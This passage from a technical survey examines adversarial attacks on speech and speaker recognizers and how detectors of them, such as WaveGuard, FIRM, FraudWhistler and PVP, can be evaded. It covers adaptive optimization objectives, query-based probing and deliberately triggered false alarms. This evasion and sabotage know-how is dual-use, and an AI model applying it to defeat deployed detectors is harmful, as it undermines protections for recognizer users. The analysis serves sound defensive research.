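An attacker gains more from evading the detector than they lose by weakening the attack. Suppose the original attack works 90% of the time and the weakened one 80%, and that the detector catches successful and failed attempts equally often. The detector misses only 7% of the original attacks, so about 6% of attempts succeed unnoticed. With the weakened attack, about 25% do.

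Even the recall of 0.69 may overstate how well the classifier detects weakened attacks. If the classifier had stayed the same and missed more attacks, its false alarms would not have changed and precision would still have been about 0.97. The drop to 0.90 suggests that the researchers retrained it on the weakened attacks, which a real defender might not be able to do. The attacker also lowered only one setting and did not include the classifier's output in the search.

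Still, attention may be a better signal than entropy, because this attack seems to work partly by drawing the model's attention. The experiment shows that the attack can work with less attention than the first version drew, but not how far an attacker could reduce it before the attack stopped working.

### Gradients and access

Entropy, logit gaps and attention weights all change smoothly with the audio samples, so an informed attacker can add the detector's score directly to the sum the attack minimizes, without the stand-ins needed against the temporal-dependency detector and WaveGuard. Against an entropy detector, making the recognizer more certain of the target phrase helps the attacker both produce that phrase and evade detection, until the recognizer becomes so certain that the recording looks suspicious.

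Research on images has found the same weakness. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) reports that adaptive attacks can easily bypass detectors of this kind by also reducing the uncertainty estimate. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) found that small changes to an image can shift the entropy of a network built to estimate its own uncertainty. Lowering the entropy, as an attacker would usually need to do here, was harder than raising it.

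An attacker can use a gradient to find how to change the noise, but not how much noise the attack will need. On the three recognizers where the quiet two-score variant reduced DistriBlock to chance level, the peak of the noise rose by 1.5, 9 and 14 decibels. Evading the temporal-dependency detector took only 1 decibel, but the noise in the attack on DistriBlock was so quiet to begin with that it was still faint after the increase.

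These detectors also need access that many defenders don't have. The company that runs a recognizer can read its probabilities and attention weights, but a customer who sends audio to a closed service and gets back only text can't compute these scores. Pizarro and colleagues name this as a limit of DistriBlock, which needs the probabilities of all tokens at every step. The customer can still use a detector that compares transcripts, but has to pay for each recording at least twice.

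## Does randomness, or several detectors at once, stop an informed attacker?

When an informed attacker can evade a detector, its designers usually try one of two remedies. They make part of the detector random, so that nobody can predict exactly what it will compute, or they run several detectors and flag a recording if any of them raises an alarm. Either remedy can increase the noise an attacker needs to add, but published tests give little reason to think it stops the attack.

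### Why averaging over random choices usually works

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) proposed randomly resizing and padding each image, a defence that Athalye and colleagues later broke. The paper gives the usual argument for randomness, which is that noise computed for one version of a system tends to fit that version too closely, and the attacker doesn't know which version will process the altered image. The defence could resize and place an image in about 12,500 ways. Its designers tested it with noise computed for a small, fixed set of these placements, and Athalye and colleagues found that the noise had overfitted to that set. EOT avoids this by drawing new placements at every step.

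EOT also doesn't need to try every version, because it averages gradients over a random sample of them. As with an opinion poll, the accuracy of that average depends on the size of the sample and how much the gradients differ, but hardly at all on the total number of versions. If the gradients for most versions point in roughly the same direction, ten draws can be enough even when there are millions of versions.

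The gradients often agree, because the defender needs the versions to behave alike on benign inputs. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a trade-off between robustness and invariance. The better a model copes with the random changes, the less those changes disturb an attack. Detectors that compare transcripts have a similar problem, because they must give benign recordings, including those of the target phrase, low scores on nearly every random draw. So there are always recordings that produce the phrase and pass nearly every time, and the attacker only has to find one close enough to the original.

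Averaging works badly when the versions differ so much that a few draws don't represent the rest, or when the attacker can't calculate a good gradient for each draw. Both problems arose with Barrage of Random Transforms, an image defence from 2019 that applies a random sequence of transformations. According to Gao and colleagues, it has 25 transformations to choose from, which allows more than six million ordered sequences of five. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the attacker then needs many samples to estimate the average.

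That defence's designers claimed that it was 24 times as accurate under attack as adversarial training. But some of its transformations had no usable gradient, so their attack relied on an approximation. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) showed that this approximation was ineffective and that an attack with exact gradients was stronger, so the defence had looked robust for three years partly because it was hard to attack properly.

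Randomness makes the attacker work harder. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) found that the BPDA and EOT attacks defeated all three random image defences it tested, but took more effort as randomness increased.

Against an attacker who can try again, however, randomness can be worse than a fixed rule, as Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. The two-number example shows how. The recognizer outputs the target phrase when x1 + x2 is at least 2, and the fixed detector flags any x2 above 0.5. Suppose a random detector instead draws a new threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 for every recording:

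| Altered recording | Size of change | Fixed detector | Random detector, one try | Random detector, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.3, 0.7) | 1.48 | always flags it | passes 17% of the time | passes at least once 84% of the time |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 1.58 | lets it pass | passes 50% of the time | almost certain to pass |
| (1.8, 0.2) | 1.81 | lets it pass | always passes | always passes |

An attacker with only one chance against the random detector needs a change of 1.81 to be certain of passing, 15% more than against the fixed detector. But an attacker who can send the same recording ten times will probably succeed with a change of 1.48, which the fixed detector would never let through. The random detector also sometimes flags benign recordings with x2 between 0.2 and 0.5.

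### FIRM: a random filter for speech

Tao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FIRM*, a workshop paper, built a detector for speech recognizers around a randomized recursive filter. A recursive filter calculates each output sample from recent input samples and from its own recent outputs. FIRM's version is

y(n) = c₀ · x(n) + c₁ · x(n−1) + c₂ · x(n−2) + c₃ · y(n−1) + c₄ · y(n−2)

The five weights are positive and add up to 1, so slow changes in the signal pass through almost intact while rapid ones largely cancel out. FIRM draws five new weights for every output sample. It then measures the word error rate between the transcripts of the filtered and unfiltered recordings.

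The randomness was often unnecessary against oblivious attacks. On 1,000 recordings made with Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, the AUC was 0.97 for FIRM and 0.99 for a similar filter with fixed weights. Randomness clearly helped only against an attack built to survive room acoustics, where the AUC was 0.97 with random weights and 0.88 with fixed ones.

Tao and colleagues then ran their own adaptive attacks on 100 recordings. Lingvo is a second recognizer. The "hidden noise" attack places noise under louder sounds.

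| Recognizer and attack | Fixed filter: AUC | Attacks caught | FIRM: AUC | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech, Carlini and Wagner | 0.62 | 25% | 0.96 | 94% |
| Lingvo, Carlini and Wagner | 0.71 | 70% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Lingvo, hidden noise | 0.76 | 75% | 1.00 | 99% |

These results may overstate how well randomness protects the detector, because the attack did not calculate gradients through the random filter itself. For a ten-second recording, a full table of how every input sample affects every later output would have about ten billion entries, which Tao and colleagues considered too many to compute. They noticed that a sample's influence mostly fades within 20 samples, so they attacked a short, simplified filter instead. They acknowledge that an attacker who modelled the filter and its randomness better might evade FIRM.

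That seems likely, because the attack was weak even without randomness. When the filter was fixed and the attacker knew its exact weights, the detector still caught at least 70% of the attacks on Lingvo. By contrast, Hussain and colleagues needed hardly any extra noise to evade the filter in WaveGuard.

An attacker also doesn't need the table with ten billion entries. Running the filter takes five multiplications per sample, or under a million for ten seconds of audio, and the backward pass takes about as many. The filter would run slowly on a graphics card, because each output depends on the one before, and EOT would repeat it for every draw, but this would only make the attack take longer. Tao and colleagues also don't report how loud the adaptive noise was, so we can't tell much from FIRM's AUC of 0.96 or more about how much noise a better attack would need.

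### FraudWhistler: six distortions for speaker recognition

In *FraudWhistler*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) attacked their own random detector more directly. The detector protects a speaker recognizer, which decides who is speaking rather than what they say. The attacker wants a recording that still sounds like the attacker's own voice but is accepted by the recognizer as someone else's.

FraudWhistler makes several distorted copies of each recording. It rounds the samples, compresses the audio, adds white noise, adds an echo, deletes short stretches and deletes frequency bands. The last four distortions involve random choices. The recognizer scores how similar each copy is to the claimed speaker's voice, and a classifier trained only on honest recordings flags unusual changes in those scores.

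Wang and colleagues had first tested 15 distortions one at a time, with an adaptive attack on each. They measured how much further the similarity score fell for adversarial recordings than for honest ones, so a higher number means the distortion separates them better. These are some of the results:

| Distortion | Random | Oblivious attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | yes | 0.68 | 0.59 |
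| Echo | yes | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Deleted frequency bands | yes | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Deleted stretches | yes | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Compression | no | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Rounding | no | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Mel inversion | no | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Down-and-up sampling | no | 0.34 | −0.09 |
| Smoothing | no | 0.43 | −0.20 |

The adaptive recordings were more stable than benign speech under smoothing and down-and-up sampling. White noise worked best among the random distortions. Mel inversion also did well, as it had in WaveGuard, but Wang and colleagues left it out because it took almost 300 times as long as the recognizer. All these tests used the same limit on the attacker's noise, so they don't show what happens when the attacker can add more.

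White noise may be less useful for protecting speech recognizers. FraudWhistler adds it at signal-to-noise ratios of 10 and 1 decibels, and at 1 decibel the noise has almost as much energy as the speech. In Olivier and Raj's tests, noise about that loud badly disrupted even the largest Whisper model, so a detector that compared transcripts after adding it would raise many false alarms.

The protected system withstood 98.7% of oblivious attacks on average. That figure includes attacks that never fooled the recognizer. The detector flagged 86% to 94% of adversarial recordings, depending on the task, and 6% to 7% of benign ones.

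Wang and colleagues attacked the whole system adaptively by searching for noise that made the recognizer accept the original recording and all six kinds of distorted copies as the target speaker. They used BPDA to handle rounding and EOT to handle the four random distortions. The success rate rose as they allowed more noise, reaching about 75% when the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 15 decibels.

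The study reports a worst-case accuracy of 84% against adaptive attacks, but the detector's accuracy falls below that when the noise is louder. Wang and colleagues asked 31 volunteers to say which recordings sounded altered. As the noise grew louder, the volunteers became more accurate and the detector less accurate, and the two were equal at 84%. Calling this the worst case assumes that a person would notice a louder attack.

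The attack may also have been weaker than intended. The formula in the paper adds the attacker's noise to the recording and then distorts the result, as the real detector does, but the printed pseudocode distorts the original recording first and adds the noise afterwards. If the program followed the pseudocode, the noise never passed through the distortions during the search. The order makes no difference only when the distortion is added white noise.

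Wang and colleagues suggest using cryptographic randomness to make the distortions unpredictable. This would stop an attacker who relies on guessing the next draw, but an attacker using EOT doesn't try to guess it. FraudWhistler's designers, like FIRM's, tested it against adaptive attacks themselves. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, most of which had been tested the same way.

### What another detector adds

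Gao suggests that defenders could use randomness differently, to force the attacker to solve several problems whose solutions don't carry over to each other. Defenders who run several detectors hope for the same thing. *ATHENA* (2020) argues for this approach in image classifiers, where no two or three transformations worked against every attack, but many different weak defences could cover each other's gaps.

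If a recording has to pass every detector, adding another never reduces the smallest change the attacker needs, but it may not increase that change either. In the two-number example, a detector that flags x2 above 0.6 adds nothing to one that flags x2 above 0.5, because any recording that passes the stricter detector also passes the other.

The second detector could instead flag x1 above 1.4. Alone it would be useless, because the oblivious attack at (1, 1) passes it. But with the limit of 0.5 on x2, any recording that passes both detectors has x1 + x2 of at most 1.9, which is too low to produce the target phrase. The detectors are strong together because no recording of the phrase can meet both limits, but that includes recordings of honest speakers. A useful pair would have to conflict only for adversarial recordings.

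False alarms add up as well. Three detectors that each flag 1% of benign recordings can together flag up to 3%. To keep the total at 1%, the defender has to loosen their thresholds, which makes each detector easier to evade.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combinations of image detectors conflict in this useful way. They took three of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner had already evaded one at a time: the network that examines the image, the network attached to the classifier's inner layers, and the density detector. No one had designed these to work together. The combination flagged an image if any of them did. He and colleagues treated the highest of the three scores as a single score and attacked it, which in the notation used earlier makes the third term of the sum

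λ · max(0, s₁ − θ₁, s₂ − θ₂, s₃ − θ₃)

Evading all three on small colour photos raised the distortion from 0.11 to 0.18. That is an increase of about 60%, but the change was still invisible. He and colleagues then checked how often an image made to evade one detector also evaded another:

| Made to evade | Also evades the network on the image | Also evades the network on inner layers | Also evades the density detector |
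|---|---|---|---|
| Network on the image | – | 43% | 96% |
| Network on inner layers | 51% | – | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | – |

They think this overlap explains why the combination was so weak. The explanation fits the density detector, which added almost nothing once an image evaded either of the trained networks. It fits the two networks less well, since each still caught about half the images made to evade the other. But the same image could evade both networks, so an attack that targeted them together could succeed with little extra distortion.

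He and colleagues also attacked *feature squeezing*, an image detector that works much like WaveGuard. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's output for the original image with its outputs for a copy with rounded pixel values and a smoothed copy. Its designers chose these two alterations to complement each other, because rounding removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few.

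| Images | No defence | Rounding alone | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Photos | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |

On digits, the combination needed 23% more distortion than rounding alone. On photos it seems to have needed less, which is hard to explain if each attack found the smallest change that worked. An image that passes the combined detector must give similar outputs with and without rounding, so it will normally fool the classifier after rounding too. The attack on rounding alone probably missed smaller changes that would have worked, so the figure of 0.945 overstates how strong rounding is.

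### Precision-Varying Prediction

The 2026 study by Pizarro and colleagues is the clearest test of combined detectors on speech. Their detector, Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP), relies on how computers round numbers. A recognizer can run in the usual 32-bit format or in either of two faster but less precise 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16. One third becomes 0.33333334 in the 32-bit format, 0.33325 in FP16 and 0.33398 in BF16. Such differences rarely change the transcript of unaltered speech, but they can disrupt an attack that only just works.

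PVP transcribes the recording in all three formats and averages the word error rates between the three pairs of transcripts. If two transcripts are "open the front door" and the third is "open the front floor", the pairs differ by 0%, 25% and 25%, so the score is about 17%. PVP uses a bell curve fitted to the scores of unattacked recordings to determine which scores are suspicious.

Pizarro and colleagues also use the formats without a detector, choosing one at random for each recording. In 41% to 51% of trials on a German recognizer, this stopped oblivious attacks from producing the exact target phrase. But an attacker who knows about the defence can include all three versions in the search.

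On English speech, PVP's AUC against oblivious attacks was 0.91 to 0.98 on the CTC and recurrent models, but only 0.75 to 0.86 on the Transformer and Whisper models. DistriBlock, the detector based on output probabilities, scored 0.94 to 0.99 across all of them. PVP's advantage is that it needs no access to those probabilities, though its user must still be able to run the recognizer in different formats.

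Pizarro and colleagues then combined the two ideas in two ways:

- The *joint score* uses PVP's score and the mean entropy of the recognizer's output.
- The *multi-precision combination* uses the mean entropy in each of the three formats and doesn't compare transcripts.

Both fit a bell curve in several dimensions, which can catch unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose benign recordings nearly always have about the same entropy in all three formats. A recording with an entropy of 0.2 in one format and 0.5 in another would be suspicious, even if both values were common on their own.

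For the adaptive attack, they replaced the single transcription loss with the average over the three formats:

[L₃₂(x + δ, t) + L_FP16(x + δ, t) + L_BF16(x + δ, t)] / 3

PVP's score is zero if all three transcripts equal the target phrase. The tests of the attack used three versions of a German CTC recognizer, one trained in the 32-bit format, one in FP16 and one in BF16, with 100 honest and 100 adversarial recordings for each. The table lists the versions in that order. The signal-to-noise ratio is averaged over short stretches of the recording, and a lower value means louder noise.

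| Detector | AUC, oblivious attack | AUC, adaptive attack | Signal-to-noise ratio, adaptive attack (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 0.92, 0.94, 0.86 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.47 | 18.0, 17.4, 18.8 |
| DistriBlock | 0.95, 0.96, 0.96 | 0.69, 0.68, 0.70 | 14.5, 15.3, 15.0 |
| Joint score | 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.64 | 8.8, 10.1, 8.4 |
| Multi-precision combination | 0.95, 0.95, 0.96 | 0.47, 0.50, 0.53 | −0.5, 3.6, 1.4 |

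Every adaptive recording produced its target phrase exactly. The oblivious recordings had ratios of 19 to 20 decibels, so evading PVP alone worsened the ratio by only about 1 to 2 decibels. Three formats that round slightly differently don't conflict much, and one recording can satisfy all of them.

Combining the detectors did not make adaptive attacks easier to detect. The joint score had the highest AUC against oblivious attacks, but under adaptive attack it did worse than DistriBlock alone, and the multi-precision combination did no better than guessing. The attacks did become noisier, however. The speech had roughly 55 to 75 times the energy of the noise when the attack evaded PVP, but only 0.9 to 2.3 times when it evaded the multi-precision combination. A listener would hear noise that loud immediately.

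This is still a much larger effect than He and colleagues found for images. Perhaps the conditions conflict more here, because the attacker has to keep the recognizer's uncertainty in a normal range in all three formats and also keep the relationship between the three values normal.

### Did the search find the quietest attack?

The noise figures are the only evidence for these combinations, and they depend on how well the attack searched. Pizarro and colleagues ran the oblivious attacks for 4,000 steps but the adaptive ones for 1,000. Adaptive attacks have more conditions to meet, so they would normally need more steps. If the noise was still falling when they stopped, evasion takes less noise than the table reports. Running the adaptive attacks for 4,000 steps and then for 16,000 would show whether the noise levels off.

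How the attack handled entropy is also unclear. The published formula contains only the transcription losses, which is enough for PVP but has no term for DistriBlock or for either combination. The noise differs greatly between detectors, so the attacks must have included something more, but the paper doesn't give its form or weight. Those details can determine whether an attack works, as with the temporal-dependency detector.

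The results for DistriBlock suggest that the searches stopped at different points. DistriBlock's AUC stayed near 0.7 with noise at about 15 decibels, while the attack on the multi-precision combination lowered its AUC to 0.5 with much louder noise. Lowering DistriBlock's AUC to 0.5 might also have required louder noise, in which case the gap between the two detectors would be smaller. PVP and the multi-precision combination are easier to compare because the attack brought both to about 0.5, with a difference of 14 to 19 decibels.

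A difference of that size could still come largely from the search. In the 2023 study of DistriBlock, the two-score variant of the attack evaded the detector on a German recognizer with noise 31 decibels quieter than the main attack used.

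## What can an attacker do without knowing how the detector works?

In most tests so far, the attackers had the detector's code and could calculate or approximate its gradient. Someone who attacks a closed service usually sees only a transcript if the service accepts a recording and a refusal if it doesn't. That attacker can still probe the detector with many recordings, or use a kind of attack that the detector's designers did not expect. They can also set off alarms on purpose instead of trying to evade the detector.

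### Learning from refusals

Each answer from the service tells the attacker which side of the threshold a recording falls on. In the two-number example, where the detector flags any x2 above 0.5, suppose the attacker has a copy of the recognizer but doesn't know what the detector measures. They find that the detector flags (1, 1) and accepts (2, 0). Every point on the straight line between the two produces the phrase, so they keep testing halfway between the last recording that passed and the last one that didn't:

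| Query | Recording | Size of change | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.58 | passes |
| 2 | (1.25, 0.75) | 1.46 | flagged |
| 3 | (1.375, 0.625) | 1.51 | flagged |
| 4 | (1.4375, 0.5625) | 1.54 | flagged |

After four queries, the smallest undetected change the attacker has found is 1.58. They know that an undetected change along this line can't be much smaller, but they never learn that the detector measures x2.

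A real recording has far more than two numbers, so the attacker also has to find out which direction to search in. One common method, natural evolution strategies (NES), estimates the gradient by trial. The attacker adds m different patterns of faint random noise, u₁ to uₘ, to the recording x and computes

(1 / (m · σ)) · [L(x + σu₁) · u₁ + … + L(x + σuₘ) · uₘ]

where L is the score the service returns and σ sets how loud the noise is. Patterns that raise the score count for more, so the sum points roughly in the direction in which the score rises. If the service returns only "accept" or "reject", L can only be 1 or 0. The probes are then informative only when x is so close to the threshold that some pass and others fail.

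### Black-box attacks on a defended speaker recognizer

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, tested the same defences against white-box and black-box attackers. The defences were 22 input transformations, not detectors, and they protected a system that identifies who is speaking. The attacker only wanted the system to name the wrong person.

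They assume the black-box attacker knows which transformation the defender uses, but their three black-box attacks don't use this knowledge. The attacks query the defended system instead of an undefended one, which an attacker who had never heard of the defence could also do.

Two of the three attacks need the system's scores. FAKEBOB uses NES with 50 probes per step for up to 200 steps, or at most 10,000 queries. SirenAttack moves a swarm of 25 candidate changes towards the best one found so far, and could take up to 225,000 queries with the settings in this study. The third attack, Kenansville, needs only the system's decisions.

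White-box adaptive attacks, which used BPDA and EOT where necessary, made most of the transformations ineffective. The black-box attacks also weakened most of the fixed transformations, but the random ones remained largely effective. A random defence may give two probes different scores because of its own noise rather than the attacker's, which makes the estimated gradient unreliable.

Compression gave mixed results. MP3 and AAC can use the same number of bits for every second of audio (constant bit rate) or more bits for complicated sounds (variable bit rate). With constant-rate AAC, the system correctly identified 76.4% of recordings when FAKEBOB's queries bypassed the compression and 23.1% when they passed through it. For constant-rate MP3, the figure fell from 71.1% to 54.2%. With variable rates it rose, so querying the defended system weakened the attack. Chen and colleagues think the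 changing bit rate made FAKEBOB's gradient estimates uninformative.

For the white-box attacker, by contrast, variable-rate compression was easier to get past than constant-rate compression. An attack using the crude form of BPDA got past variable-rate compression with noise only about 4 decibels louder than without a defence. Against constant-rate compression, the noise was 18 to 20 decibels louder. Crude BPDA assumes that compression leaves the audio unchanged, which is closer to the truth for variable-rate compression because it changes the audio less.

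This result is not strong evidence for either type of compression. When the noise had a fixed limit, the white-box attack on constant-rate compression did no better than one that ignored the compression. Prescott and colleagues saw the same pattern with neural codecs, where a better gradient made the attack much stronger. An attacker who fails against variable-rate compression could instead use the attack that ignores it, if they can query an undefended copy of the system.

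Chen and colleagues also built some of the transformations into a second speaker recognizer and trained it adversarially. The table shows the percentage of 2,887 recordings, from 251 speakers, that the recognizer still identified correctly under adaptive attack. "Clustering" groups similar frames, starting from randomly chosen ones, and replaces each group with its average.

| Defence | Random | White-box, 100 steps | FAKEBOB | SirenAttack | Kenansville |
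|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial training alone | no | 53.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 0.03 |
| With smoothing | no | 43.1 | 83.6 | 87.1 | 0.03 |
| With rounding | no | 64.1 | 79.8 | 88.8 | 0.3 |
| With added noise | yes | 59.2 | 94.7 | 95.4 | 39.8 |
| With clustering | yes | 85.5 | 98.1 | 97.4 | 39.9 |

The two random defences did best against all three black-box attacks, even though FAKEBOB now used 300 probes per step. Kenansville caused by far the most errors, although it gets the least information from the system. It also changes the audio much more. In the earlier tests, the speech had only about 7 times as much energy as Kenansville's change, but more than 1,000 times as much as FAKEBOB's or SirenAttack's.

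These results probably overstate how well randomness would protect a detector beside a speech recognizer. The attacker in this study had to estimate everything by probing. Someone who attacks a freely available recognizer can calculate its gradient exactly and use all their queries on the detector. On the other hand, FAKEBOB and SirenAttack relied on scores, whereas a detector may return only a refusal. A defender can also easily notice thousands of nearly identical recordings from one account.

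### Garbling speech by removing parts of it

A detector that looks for unstable transcripts may miss an attack that only garbles speech, because the attack has no target phrase to disrupt. WaveGuard missed one such attack, by Wu and Rajan.

*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Kenansville attack, named after a town in Florida because a recognizer transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville". The attack splits a recording into its component frequencies, deletes the faintest ones and puts the rest back together, without adding any computed noise. If the transcript is still correct, it deletes more, and if the transcript is wrong, it restores some. By halving the range each time, it finds the smallest deletion that makes the transcript wrong in fewer than 15 queries. A second version splits the sound into patterns calculated from the recording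 itself instead of fixed frequencies.

The attack works because recognizers rely on faint parts of speech that people hardly notice. Changing a single speech sound can cause a wrong transcription. In one example, Facebook's Wit service transcribed "she had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year" as "nope".

Abdullah and colleagues then tested the temporal-dependency detector with Google's speech service, using 266 recordings they had altered and 534 ordinary ones. The detector was set to cut each recording at its halfway point. Its AUC was 0.527, barely better than guessing, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported 0.936 for the attacks they tested. The attack wasn't designed to evade the detector, and the assumed attacker didn't know it was there.

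A likely reason is that deleting faint components damages each stretch of speech separately. The first half of the recording is then just as hard to recognize with or without the second half, and the two transcripts contain the same mistakes.

The test has two weaknesses. Abdullah and colleagues left out the 20% of altered recordings for which Google returned no transcript. This favoured the detector. Two empty transcripts agree perfectly, so including those recordings would have lowered the AUC to 0.52 or less. More seriously, Yang and colleagues had used DeepSpeech, and nobody ran a conventional attack on Google's service for comparison, so part of the drop may come from the change of recognizer.

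Listeners may also notice more than the study concludes. In a telephone test with 61 people, average accuracy was 98% for unaltered speech and 90% for altered speech. The p-value was 0.024, and Abdullah and colleagues call the difference insignificant because they had chosen a strict limit of 0.01. It would have been significant at the more usual limit of 0.05.

Abdullah and colleagues imagine an attacker who is a dissident whose phone calls a government transcribes automatically and searches for keywords. The dissident needs to get past a detector, because an alarm could lead a person to listen to the call, and also can't send test queries to the government's recognizer. They estimated that recordings made to fool Google's model for phone calls would fool each of four other recognizers at least 42% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because they calculated it from how much distortion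 each recognizer could withstand and didn't test the recordings on those recognizers.

### Rebuilding the speech

The feature-based attack by Liao and colleagues needs no queries either. Recordings computed on Whisper-small also caused errors in other recognizers, with word error rates of 53.0% on the large Whisper model, 42.1% on wav2vec 2.0 and 39.8% on HuBERT, another network with a CTC output.

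The attack doesn't resemble the small additions to a waveform that many defences are built to stop. On Whisper-small with ordinary adversarial training, it caused an error rate of 71.3%, compared with 30.3% for the best waveform attack. With a filter that removes high frequencies, the rates were 68.4% and 42.0%.

WaveGuard, used as a cleaner, removed almost all of the feature-based attack's advantage in English. It was less effective on Mandarin speech, where the character error rate was 70.3% under the feature-based attack and 59.5% under the best waveform attack.

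Liao and colleagues also tested PVP Vote, a variant of Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP), again to improve the transcript rather than to raise an alarm. It gave no protection against the feature-based attack, where the word error rate was 75.4% without the defence and 78.6% with it. Against one of the strongest waveform attacks, it lowered the rate only from 78.8% to 78.3%. These figures suggest that strong untargeted attacks may produce few of the differences between number formats that the PVP detector relies on, but they don't settle the question, because the three transcripts could still be wrong in different ways.

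Manual review might not catch this attack. When volunteers transcribed the altered recordings, their word error rate was only 5.5%. A reviewer listening to a flagged recording would probably hear ordinary speech and dismiss the flag as a false alarm.

Comparing transcripts also requires a recognizer that works reasonably well, so anything that degrades its output can weaken the detector. Some researchers call evasion attacks that target this dependence *partial adversarial attacks*, and they propose a detector that does not use the recognizer's output. It runs its own attack on every incoming recording and measures how much the energy of the noise changes. The first attack on a recording usually changes this energy more than a second one does, so a small change suggests that someone has already attacked the recording. An attacker who knew of this check could try to imitate the noise energy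 of ordinary speech.

### Setting off alarms on purpose

A detector also gives an attacker a way to stop honest people from using the system. To cause a false alarm, the attacker only has to raise the score. An attacker with access to the detector would minimize

‖δ‖² + λ · max(0, θ − s(x + δ))

which has no term for the transcript. In the two-number example, suppose an honest speaker says the target phrase and the recording is (1.8, 0.3). The detector accepts it, but raising x2 by slightly more than 0.2 sets off the alarm. The smallest change that evades the detector, starting from a recording at (0, 0), is 1.58, about eight times as large.

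Short commands seem especially vulnerable when a detector compares transcripts. If a speaker says "stop" and WaveGuard's two transcripts differ in two of the four letters, the character error rate is 50%, which is above all five of WaveGuard's thresholds for DeepSpeech.

An attacker who knows nothing about the detector can still use it to get other people's recordings refused, if they can add noise to those recordings. The noise can come from an oblivious attack, which is designed to fool the speech recognizer without accounting for the detector. If the detector catches 95% of oblivious attacks, the attacker can get 95% of the altered recordings refused. Improving detection of these attacks makes the sabotage more reliable, and lowering the detection threshold to catch more of them also reduces the noise needed to trigger the detector.

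The attacker can also overload the people who check the alarms. The hypothetical service with a million commands a day already raises about 10,000 false alarms. An attacker who submitted another 10,000 oblivious attacks would nearly double the number of recordings to review and could hide a serious attack among them.

The adaptive tests of speech detectors described above count an attack as successful only when a recording gets past the detector. They don't measure how little noise would make a detector reject honest speech, so they can't show how serious this threat is in practice.

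### Running up the cost of checking

Some detectors take far longer than others. Pizarro and colleagues measured an average of 7.36 seconds per recording for noise flooding and 0.08 seconds for PVP, on the same type of graphics card. At a million recordings a day, noise flooding would need about 85 of these cards and PVP would need one. An attacker who sent another 100,000 recordings a day would add enough work for eight or nine cards with noise flooding, but only about a tenth of a card with PVP. The attacker could send ordinary speech and wouldn't have to compute anything.

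*Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (2018) proposes adding random noise to a recording until the recognizer's answer changes. The detector uses the amount of noise needed as its score, which is usually lower for adversarial recordings than for ordinary ones. The search has no fixed length, so the recordings that best withstand noise are likely to take the longest to check. An attacker could choose very clear speech to waste the most time. PVP, by contrast, always makes three transcriptions, which limits the computation for a recording of a given length.

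Some attacks already target the availability of speech recognizers. Liao and colleagues included one, SlothSpeech, in their comparison but measured only its effect on the transcript. If an attack slows a recognizer, a detector that transcribes each recording two or three times could multiply the delay.

### Playing the attack through a loudspeaker

All of this changes when the attacker has to play the sound to a microphone instead of sending a file. Park and colleagues call sending a file an "over-line" attack and playing the sound an "over-air" attack. In an over-air attack, the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all change the recording before the recognizer receives it.

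Having to play each query aloud makes probing much harder. In the study by Chen and colleagues, test recordings for the first speaker recognizer averaged 4.3 seconds. At that length, FAKEBOB's 10,000 queries would take about 12 hours to play and SirenAttack's 225,000 more than 11 days. Background noise and small movements would also change the sound a little each time, disturbing the attacker's estimates much as a random defence does.

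Attacks that only garble the speech seem to survive playback better. Liao and colleagues played 100 altered English recordings through a loudspeaker in a room and recorded them with smartphones. The word error rate was 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for unaltered recordings played the same way. They call this test preliminary, with only three speakers and the phone facing the loudspeaker, and they don't mention any defence. Abdullah and colleagues sent Kenansville recordings over a mobile phone network, which compresses the sound and loses some of the data. Many recordings still caused errors, but the experiment didn't include the detector.

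Causing false alarms is probably the easiest of these attacks to carry out through the air, because the recognizer doesn't have to transcribe a particular phrase after the sound has crossed the room. Sound that disrupts recognition unpredictably may be enough. Even ordinary loud noise might work against some detectors, though it would be easy to hear.

An adaptive attack that evades a detector through the air has to meet the most conditions. The recognizer must output the target phrase and the detector must accept the recording, both after the room has changed the sound. With r(x + δ) for the altered recording as the microphone picks it up, the attacker could minimize

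‖δ‖² + average over many rooms r of [c · L(r(x + δ), t) + λ · max(0, s(r(x + δ)) − θ)]

This is EOT with simulated rooms as the random draws. Qin et al. used the same idea where there was no detector to evade. Tramèr et al., Hussain et al. and Pizarro et al. all gave their adaptive recordings to the recognizer as files, so their results show that evasion is possible that way, but not how much louder the noise would have to be if the recordings were played through the air.

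## Is detecting an attack easier than resisting it?

A robust recognizer has to output the right words even after an attacker has altered the recording, while a detector can just reject the recording, so researchers have mostly considered detection the easier task. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection is easier only by a factor of two in the size of the change, if computing time doesn't matter. Anyone with a detector that works against every change up to a certain size can use it to build a classifier that resists every change up to half that size.

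### Turning a detector into a classifier

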